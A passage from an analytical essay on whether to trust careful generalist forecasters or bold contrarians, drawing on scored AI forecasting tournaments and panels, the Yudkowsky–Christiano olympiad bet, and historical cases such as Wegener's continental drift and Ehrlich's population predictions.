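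Christiano's warning should persuade a listener more than another warning from Yudkowsky. Christiano had argued for a more hopeful view, and he named the evidence that changed his mind, including the mathematical results and METR's finding. In the invented example of 1,000 possible changes, a hedgehog's warning was ten times as likely to be right when the fox warned too. That figure doesn't apply to AI, and Christiano isn't fully independent of Yudkowsky, since the two have debated each other's arguments for years. But a rule that favours foxes now gives the warning more weight than it did when Yudkowsky was its best-known advocate.

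Christiano could still be overreacting to a few dramatic months. He is also only one fox, and he acknowledged that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training methods for now. Even if he is right, his warning has very different practical implications from Yudkowsky's. If the risk is 50%, Shah's pandemic work keeps half its value, and precautions have a good chance of helping.

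## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Four early writers are too few to test a rule about whom to trust, and nobody scored most of their predictions about AI. But since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people for probabilities on questions about AI that resolve by a set date. Enough of those dates have passed to compare people with a good general forecasting record against people who know the field.

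### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of discussion, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

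By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The last two rows of the table give the average scores when each probability is treated as a yes-or-no forecast.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
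|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Average logarithmic score (closer to zero is better) | −2.60 | −1.55 |

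AI improved faster than either group expected, but the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The gap of 1.04 in the logarithmic score means that the experts typically gave 2.8 times as much probability to what happened. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and a factor of about three is a safer estimate.

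For the olympiad forecasts, the Brier scores of 0.955 for the superforecasters and 0.835 for the experts look like similar failures. The logarithmic scores, −3.77 and −2.45, show a larger gap because the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

A single gold medal can't prove that 2.3% was too low. On either score, though, the superforecasters' figure had the better expected result only if the true chance was below about 5%. The difference between the forecasts could also have decided whether to take a precaution costing 5% of the harm it would prevent.

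### The rest of the tournament

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

The experts were readier to expect change, which made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

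Someone who always sided with the group expecting more change would therefore have done better on AI and worse on climate technology. The experts on AI and on climate were different people, but both groups expected more progress in their own field than the generalists did. With only two fields, it is hard to tell whether the AI experts knew something the generalists didn't or were just enthusiastic about a technology that happened to advance quickly.

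Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, scored better than the individual forecasters. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule did better overall even though it can't anticipate any advance in AI. This supports the complaint behind premise 3, that a good average score can hide failure on the questions where the world changed most. It is an equally good reason not to choose any adviser, fox or not, by average score alone.

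The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on human extinction to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. So neither the people most worried about AI nor those who dismissed the danger had forecast noticeably better. With 38 questions, only some about AI, the institute could easily have missed a weak relationship.

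A harder test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If he has, the experts' logarithmic score will be better by 2.2, compared with 1.3 on the olympiad question.

### Experts are not the same as hedgehogs

The tournament compared people selected for accuracy with people selected for knowledge, so it doesn't directly test foxes against hedgehogs, and an AI expert may well be a fox. The experts' 8.6% forecast for the olympiad was itself tentative, and anyone relying on it would not have expected the gold medal.

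The comparison tests the rule of trusting careful generalists with a proven record, which is close to the rule at issue. A listener who followed the tested rule in 2022 would have given the AI results about 40% as much probability as the experts did. That is evidence for premise 3, at least for one subject over three years. But it would have improved the listener's forecasts about hydrogen and made little difference overall.

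The tournament provides no such support for premise 2, that hedgehogs are over-represented among those who foresee regime changes. Testing that premise would require measuring the experts' thinking styles and checking whether the most hedgehog-like experts gave the AI results the highest probabilities.

### The olympiad bet

There is one comparison between a hedgehog and a fox, on the same olympiad question. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to bet on the pace of AI, so they looked for a prediction on which they disagreed and that would soon be settled. They chose whether an AI built before the contest would win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025.

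Christiano, who had been at the olympiad in 2008, looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and said at least 16%, which Christiano then treated as 16%. The table shows their figures beside those from the tournament, although the tournament began some months later, when fewer contests remained.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
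|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | −2.53 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | −1.83 |

They agreed that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one *bit* of credit, which is a doubling, because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome, 92%, was just 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. A listener who had trusted the two equally would therefore give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold medal, but would have given Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight without one.

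Christiano originally derived those weights from the bet, but later agreed they were unreasonable as advice because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. One reader suggested that a gold medal should raise Yudkowsky's relative weight by only about 5%. Doubling it is correct if the listener is only deciding which of two fixed sets of probabilities to use. It is much too large a change if the listener is deciding whose judgement to trust about human extinction, which depends on many things besides school mathematics.

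Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, argues that the result revealed little about progress because the problems were unusual. According to difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team, only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems of easy or medium difficulty. The sixth problem, which neither model solved, was among the three hardest in that period.

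This was roughly how Christiano had thought an AI might win. He reasoned that with four contests to enter, one might well be easy enough, and he separately put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. He also said beforehand that he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. His view of what was difficult for machines was therefore more accurate than his 8% forecast.

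Yudkowsky's forecast was also not very contrarian. One reader thought that most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. Another reader opened a play-money prediction market, where the probability stood at 58% before a trader bet it down to 40%. The hedgehog's forecast was better than the fox's, but many readers apparently had a better forecast than either.

Christiano thinks like a fox and knows AI well, and his figure was much closer to the experts' than to the superforecasters'. He is only one person, but his figure suggests that the superforecasters may have gone wrong because they were unfamiliar with AI rather than because they reasoned like foxes. If so, a listener could have corrected the error by asking foxes who knew the subject.

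### People who expected rapid progress

The forecasts for 2025 came from a very different group. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

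Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Epoch describes the survey as tracking a particular view of the future, in which AI automates AI research and its abilities then surge. That view is close to a hedgehog's single main idea, so if believing it distorted people's short-term judgement, their forecasts for the year should have been much too high.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
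|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
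| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five tests were mostly close, and the clearest miss was on hacking, where the median was too low. People who expected a great deal from AI still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. They overestimated how much the public would worry, perhaps because a forecaster absorbed in a technology can easily assume that everyone else is about to notice it too.

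These forecasters had an easier task than the tournament's participants. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, and OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A forecast of 40% is much less bold when the best score is already 24%. The figures are also medians, so we can't tell from them how reliable any one believer was.

Epoch compared survey respondents who expected the all-capable machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups scored about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Knowing when someone expected the machines was therefore little help in judging their forecasts for the next twelve months. Similarly, the tournament showed no link between accuracy and fear of extinction.

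### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest continuing record comes from a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. About 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public answer the same questions. Tetlock co-wrote the paper.

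The average expert on the panel predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. The original paper misreported this widely repeated figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

A panellist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would vote for "rapid" would answer 23%. So would someone who saw a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would vote for "rapid", and otherwise expected no such votes. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem. The figure shouldn't be compared with company leaders' predictions as if it were the experts' probability of rapid progress.

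On most of the early questions, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Both groups sometimes predicted far too little. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only about 15 problems, so each one changed the score by almost seven percentage points, but the median expert had still expected 33% to take five years. A quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030, so some careful generalists did expect rapid progress.

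The superforecasters have since raised their forecasts more than the experts have. Both groups on the panel twice forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in the nine months to spring 2026, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

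The same survey asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning roughly an affordable system that outperforms all but the best professionals at nearly all desk work. Experts gave a median 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it did. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047. Both years assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050.

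Foxes can evidently change their minds about a transformation, even if they start out too low, but it is less clear whether they are changing fast enough. The panel also forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated a new Anthropic model's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

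### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on that survey, gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

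Two of the problems were settled within about 14 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that some 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours and built on a strategy by two Spanish mathematicians. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and a computer had checked every step in the language Lean. Two organisations behind Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

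The panel's 10% forecast may nevertheless score well. The question counts a solution only if the Clay Institute credibly reports one, and if most of a group of five specialists agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), the institute won't consider a solution until at least two years after its publication. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute has called the Riemann proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it.

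If the question requires the Clay Institute's formal recognition, the answer for 2027 will be no, and a 10% forecast will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If a public acknowledgement is enough, the answer could be yes, in which case the same forecast will score 0.81. Neither score would fairly measure how well the panellists understood AI, because some of them were forecasting whether the mathematics would be done and others whether the institute would formally recognise it in time.

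In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel's research, explains that he cut his forecast for 2027 to 2% because the prize rules required a two-year wait. He gave 40% for 2030, when the wait mattered less, and 80% for 2040. His 2% is therefore not evidence that superforecasters dismissed the possibility.

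The forecasts for later dates are a better guide to what the panel thought AI could do. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, so the superforecasters were no more cautious than the experts on this question. Judged by the mathematics alone, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% gets 0.36. The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts gave at least 50%, which scores 0.25 or better.

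Many of the panellists with low forecasts relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate implies about a 9% chance that anyone finds another solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures are very close to the panel's medians, but this could be a coincidence, since the panel's forecasts were based on many different arguments. Panellists with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant, and this time they were right.

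Other crowds did somewhat better or worse depending on the question. In November 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance in answer to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). A stricter Metaculus question required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

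Mayland's figure for 2030 was higher mainly because he gave considerable weight to a bold claim by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, though he did not take it at face value. In January 2025 Hassabis had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and about two months too early on the timing, but a rival company solved it first.

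Another panellist cited the opposite view from the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. A listener who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose whether to believe a company head with a commercial interest in optimism or the president of the institute that set the problems.

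## Whether the right contrarians could be told from the wrong ones in advance

A listener can't do better than giving every hedgehog the same small weight unless some sign, visible beforehand, is more common among the hedgehogs who turn out right. Two proposed places to look for such a sign are a person's other opinions and the way they state the claim.

### Judging people by old disputes

Yudkowsky made the first proposal in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He guessed that some people are drawn to minority views in general, so someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. But he thought a smaller group held minority views because they had weighed the evidence well. To find them, he suggested polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of contrarian views and looking for clusters of people with similar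 answers. A few questions with known answers, which he called "slam-dunks", would show which cluster to trust.

Yudkowsky could think of only three suitable anchors: atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality), and the rejection of "p-zombies" (imagined beings physically identical to people but without consciousness). If people who passed this test were much likelier than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into it more deeply, though he didn't say he would believe in it. He wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat", and mostly preferred to examine the arguments themselves.

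In 2015 Alexander asked on Slate Star Codex, his earlier blog, whether there is a *general factor of correctness*, meaning that people who are right about one controversy are right about others more often than chance would explain. Psychologists infer general intelligence in a similar way, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Alexander half-jokingly suggested finding economists who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when most archaeologists still rejected the idea, and following their investment advice.

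A plain count of correct answers would put people who always agree with the experts at the top. Alexander therefore suggested scoring people only on their disagreements with the experts, adding a point each time they were right and subtracting one each time they were wrong.

### Whether being right carries over

The evidence for such a factor is thin. Alexander looked at a survey of readers of Less Wrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published his proposal, and found that better-calibrated readers were more likely to believe in global warming (a correlation of 0.13) and to support immigration (0.06). But he called his measure of calibration very ad hoc, and believing in global warming isn't a contrarian view. He found the superforecasters more intriguing because they kept beating other people despite having little specialist knowledge, but the tournament had tested them only on world affairs.

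A link of that size would help a listener only slightly. Suppose that 10% of the contrarians on an open question are right, and that half of them pass a test on an old dispute. If passing correlates at 0.13 with being right on the open question, about 14% of those who pass are right, compared with 6% of those who fail. Several tests would help much more, since someone who passed five independent tests of this quality would have about a 42% chance of being right.

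But independent tests are hard to find. Alexander imagined an economics profession split evenly between two schools, in which two-thirds of one school and one-third of the other had correctly believed that the Americas were settled early. One reader pointed out that the members of a school may have got that belief from the same source, in which case their hundreds of correct answers amount to one lucky guess.

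The correlation could also come entirely from the people with the poorest judgment. Alexander suspected that people who believe in Bigfoot and astrology are worse than average at judging other things, and he had worked on an unpublished study in which poorly calibrated people believed more in the paranormal. Such a correlation would help a listener rule out some advisers but not choose among the careful ones.

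### Choosing the test questions

Many physicists reject many-worlds, so it is an odd choice for a settled question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people who can't follow the mathematics shouldn't be sure of it. Another replied that the anchors have to be true but don't have to be easy. But then someone has to decide which answers are true, and a layperson who could do that reliably would need the test less.

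The test quickly becomes useless as the answer to the old dispute becomes less certain. In the example above, if the answer treated as right has only a 60% chance of being right, passing one test raises a contrarian's chance from 10% to about 11%.

Yudkowsky's anchors were also his own opinions, so he was certain to pass. Someone else might have asked in 2006 whether neural networks would lead to intelligent machines, a test that Hinton would have passed and Yudkowsky would have failed. Anyone with a long enough list of old disputes can choose ones that favor their own side, even without meaning to. If two rival camps have each been right in ten of twenty disputes, either can pick three that it got right.

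Yudkowsky acknowledged that his three anchors had more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition, and that adding anchors from other fields would make it more likely that one was wrong. One commenter added that announcing the anchors weakens them, because people who want to seem rational can learn the answers.

Even when everyone now considers a question settled, the test can favor the wrong person. A reader of Alexander's post gave the example of Antarctica. Aristotle proposed a southern continent on little evidence. In 1814, after ships had sailed further and further south without finding one, the explorer Matthew Flinders wrote that it had "no probability". The test would favor Aristotle, even though Flinders, while far too certain, had much better evidence.

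### Why contrarian ideas reach a layperson

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism* (2024) gives a reason to distrust the contrarians laypeople are most likely to hear. The blogger who wrote it used to take many of them seriously, but came to think that their ideas spread for reasons unrelated to truth. Caplan's book against the value of education has many readers, but hardly anyone reads the dull literature review that found significant benefits. Many people enjoy blogs about Austrian economics, a school outside the mainstream, but almost nobody bothers to write one against it. Contrarians can then make their opponents look like timid officials, even though some of them have studied the question obsessively for years.

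Alexander described another reason in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010). If the obvious arguments favour one side of an unclear question and only subtle ones favour the other, people can look clever by taking the second side, even if it is wrong. A listener who is impressed by subtle arguments will therefore hear many of them from people who are mistaken.

The blogger reported that contrarian cases did not hold up whenever they examined one closely. But the blogger both chose the cases and judged who had won, which weakens this evidence. Several readers disputed the verdicts, including the one on the origin of COVID-19. Another reader pointed out that a contrarian who is both right and persuasive wins people over, and the view stops being contrarian. For example, few people now consider it contrarian to say that many small psychology studies are unreliable. A list of today's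 contrarian views leaves out those successes.

One commenter still thought contrarians were worth listening to, because they had been right "big-time" about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID-19. The blogger replied that contrarianism wasn't what had made those people right. Both could be correct, since the commenter's point is about how much a correct prediction is worth, as in premise 4, and the blogger's is about how to recognise one beforehand.

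### Signs in the claim itself

A listener can also judge the claim rather than the person. They can check whether it comes with a date and an account of how the predicted event would happen, and whether it implies smaller predictions that could fail along the way. They can ask whether the speaker will bet on it or say what would change their mind. All of these make a mistake easier to catch, but mistaken people can supply them too, especially if they are sincere.

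In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, quotes their warning that our descendants would not starve but "be squeezed to death". Their prediction had an exact date and a simple mechanism in which population growth would keep accelerating. Their formula was fairly accurate at first, giving about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. It was far off by 2010, giving 10.9 billion when there were about 7 billion.

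### Wegener around 1930

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. This would explain why distant continents have similar fossils and rocks, and why some regions once had very different climates. Most geologists, particularly in the United States, rejected the idea in the 1920s. By the early 1970s it was part of plate tectonics, the unifying theory of geology.

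Wegener had no good mechanism for continental drift. He suggested that the Earth's rotation or the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents, but these forces were orders of magnitude too weak, as Scientus' *Wegener Continental Drift* explains. Critics correctly pointed this out, and a listener who insisted on a good mechanism would have dismissed him.

But better mechanisms soon appeared. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents and carries them along, which is close to the modern explanation. The historian Naomi Oreskes writes in *Continental Drift* that geologists read and cited Holmes widely, but opposition to drift didn't soften. She concludes that the lack of a mechanism can't be why they rejected it. According to Henry Frankel, quoted in another article called *Continental Drift*, geologists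 later accepted plate tectonics without a mechanism.

Wegener also made a prediction that could fail. He inferred from longitudes measured on an island off East Greenland between 1823 and 1906 that Greenland was moving west by about 30 metres a year. *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper report from 1934, describes how Hans Jelstrup tested this in 1932 with the latest instruments and radio time signals. Jelstrup found an apparent shift of 615 metres since 1870. After allowing for errors, he attributed at least 250 metres to real movement, or about 4 metres a year. The report called this "valuable confirmation" of Wegener's views.

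The test couldn't have detected the drift, and the theory, though true, passed because of measurement errors. Continents move by 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so Greenland would have moved only about 2 to 6 metres in those 62 years. The error in Jelstrup's measurement was up to 22.5 metres, and the errors in the older ones were much larger.

American geologists also criticised Wegener for reasoning like a hedgehog, which is the best historical support for premise 3, that a rule favouring foxes gives too little weight to people who are right. They believed in the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which scientists weigh the evidence against several explanations at once and keep their theories modest. They thought Wegener had started with one grand theory and gone looking for evidence. The British geologist Philip Lake, quoted in Discover's *Continental Drift*, similarly complained that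 Wegener was "not seeking truth; he is advocating a cause".

But style was only one of their objections. Oreskes says drift also contradicted the American account of how the Earth's crust floats, which had predicted gravity measurements very precisely. And it undermined the principle that geologists should interpret the past by the present. The Americans kept their theory of the crust and rejected drift. A listener who applied the fox-favouring rule to both sides would have discounted some of the critics too.

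The most useful clue at the time was the weakness of the alternatives to continental drift. Three separate lines of evidence had refuted the older theory that the Earth was shrinking and wrinkling. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, explained the fossils shared between continents by proposing that strips of land had once joined the continents and then sunk. The only evidence for most of these land bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. A layperson could have understood that weakness without calculating any forces, and it was a good reason to take drift seriously.

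Chester Longwell, a geologist who had opposed continental drift since the 1920s, conceded in 1968 that its supporters may have been right but said they had mostly relied on "the wrong reasons". Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) interprets his remark as sour grapes. Oreskes's account only partly supports Longwell, since later work largely confirmed Wegener's evidence, though not the forces he proposed or the speeds he estimated.

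### Ehrlich around 1970

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that the battle to feed humanity was over. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes his prediction that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever anyone did. According to Econlib (2015), he said in 1970 that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

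Someone who counted the signs that a contrarian is right would have preferred Ehrlich in 1970 to Wegener in 1930. Ehrlich's mechanism, a population growing faster than its food supply, was familiar and easy to follow. He gave dates, so his predictions could be proved wrong within a few years. But he was wrong, and the food supply per person has increased since the 1980s.

His clear predictions did at least let a listener stop believing him quickly. By 1980 the decade in which he had predicted mass starvation had ended without it. Wegener's supporters had to wait until the 1960s for magnetic measurements of the sea floor to settle the matter. Checkable predictions with near dates therefore limit how long a listener stays fooled, but they are a poor guide to whom to believe at the start.

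Wegener's claim was also more clearly contrarian than Ehrlich's. Many informed people in the 1960s shared Ehrlich's fear. In 1965 the American ambassador to India told a Senate subcommittee that the approaching famine threatened "the most colossal catastrophe in history". Ehrlich presented this common fear as a certainty. Because the fear was common, a listener in 1970 who counted expert opinion would have had another reason to find him more credible than Wegener.

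### The bet with Simon

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become scarcer, and let Ehrlich choose the materials. Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each. If their inflation-adjusted prices had risen by 1990, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if they had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

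Ehrlich's willingness to bet wasn't a sign that he was right. Ridley (2026) recalls in *The battle to feed humanity is over* that Ehrlich rushed to accept "before other greedy people jump in". The terms were attractive. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, because prices can't fall below zero, while his possible winnings had no limit.

Losing the bet wasn't strong evidence against Ehrlich either. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) checked each metal in every decade since 1900 and found that the two men would each have won about half the time. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's *Luck or Skill?* (2009) treated the five metals as a bundle and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets between 1900 and 2007. If prices fell in 40% of decades under Ehrlich's view of scarcity and in 50% under Simon's, a fall would have a likelihood ratio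 of only 1.25 in Simon's favour.

The longer record is more informative, and it fits Simon's view better than Ehrlich's. Our World in Data found that the prices of the five metals had changed little in over a century, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900. But metal prices were a strange test of Ehrlich, whose most famous forecast was about food.

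Ehrlich later joined in offering Simon a second bet, on 15 trends he expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, such as carbon dioxide in the air and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused because he thought the trends were too disconnected from human welfare, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026). Choosing what to bet on has the same problem as choosing Yudkowsky's anchors, because each side prefers the questions it expects to do well on.

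People who lose a bet do not necessarily change their minds. The environmental writer Donella Meadows describes a $100 bet on rising temperatures that a sceptic named Ellsaesser lost to the climate scientist James Hansen. "I think he lucked out", Ellsaesser said, and kept his opinion. Ridley reports in *Ehrlich's anti-human legacy* that in 2023, more than fifty years after *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones". A listener who wants to know what would count as failure therefore needs to find out before the result is in.

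Some scientists still admire Ehrlich's foresight. A tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* called him a "visionary", and Demsas (2026) attacked it for this in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. If people dispute even his record, they will struggle to agree on a list of settled questions for judging everyone else.

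## Trusting one person or drawing on many

A listener in 1930 who couldn't tell whether Wegener was right about continental drift could have thought the theory unlikely and still paid someone to look for better evidence. The argument against favouring foxes omits this option because it treats "weight" as a single quantity that a listener divides among advisers.

### Four uses for a warning

A listener can believe a hedgehog's warning, raise their own probability estimate somewhat, investigate the claim, or fund the hedgehog's work. These responses require very different levels of confidence.

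In the earlier case, a hedgehog warns, a fox is silent and the change has a 6.2% chance of happening. If preparing costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10, the listener should neither believe the warning nor prepare. But suppose an investigation would confirm 80% of the warnings that are right and 10% of those that are wrong. About 35% of the confirmed warnings would then be right, which is enough to justify preparing. Investigating first and preparing only after a confirmation saves 0.35 units per warning on average, so an investigation that costs less than that is worthwhile.

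When Garfinkel and Ngo argued over Yudkowsky, Garfinkel was mainly discussing whom to believe and Ngo what to investigate.

A funder deciding whether to support an idea needs to know how much one more researcher would add. That depends on both how likely the idea is to be true and how many people are already working on it.

### Kuhn on dogma

In 1961 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a talk called "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research". Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that by "dogma" Kuhn meant a deep commitment to a *paradigm* (the theory, methods and model solutions that a field shares) and an expectation that the paradigm's puzzles have solutions. On this reading, the talk is milder than its title, which sounds like a defence of hedgehogs.

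This commitment stops scientists from abandoning a good theory at the first difficulty. When Newton's law of gravitation didn't seem to fit the Moon's orbit, some scientists proposed changing the law. In 1750, about 60 years after Newton published it, a solution appeared that left the law intact. Commitment also helps scientists notice when a theory really is failing, because they know exactly what to expect after years of detailed work.

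The philosopher Karl Popper considered uncritical work of this kind a danger to science. Kuhn seems to have regretted the word "dogma". According to Schindler, he avoided using it to describe ordinary research in his main book and refused to let anyone reprint the paper.

Kuhn's paper gives lone hedgehogs little support. Marletta (2013), in *Dogmatism, Learning and Scientific Pratices*, distinguishes an individual's overconfidence from a community's adherence to its shared practices, and reads Kuhn as defending the latter. That sort of dogma would have helped Wegener's critics more than Wegener. But a problem Kuhn raised in a later essay does concern hedgehogs. A new theory needs people to develop it before the evidence favours it, and nobody will if they all follow the evidence in the same way.

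### Kitcher's division of labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher took up that problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. At noon an experiment moves the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against it. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all change sides at once. Each chemist has behaved rationally, but the community has put all its effort into a theory that is barely ahead.

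Kitcher thought it was incomplete to reply that scientists can believe one theory and work on another. Someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to work on the theory she thinks is probably false. Working on it makes sense only if she cares about what the whole community finds out, or has some other motive.

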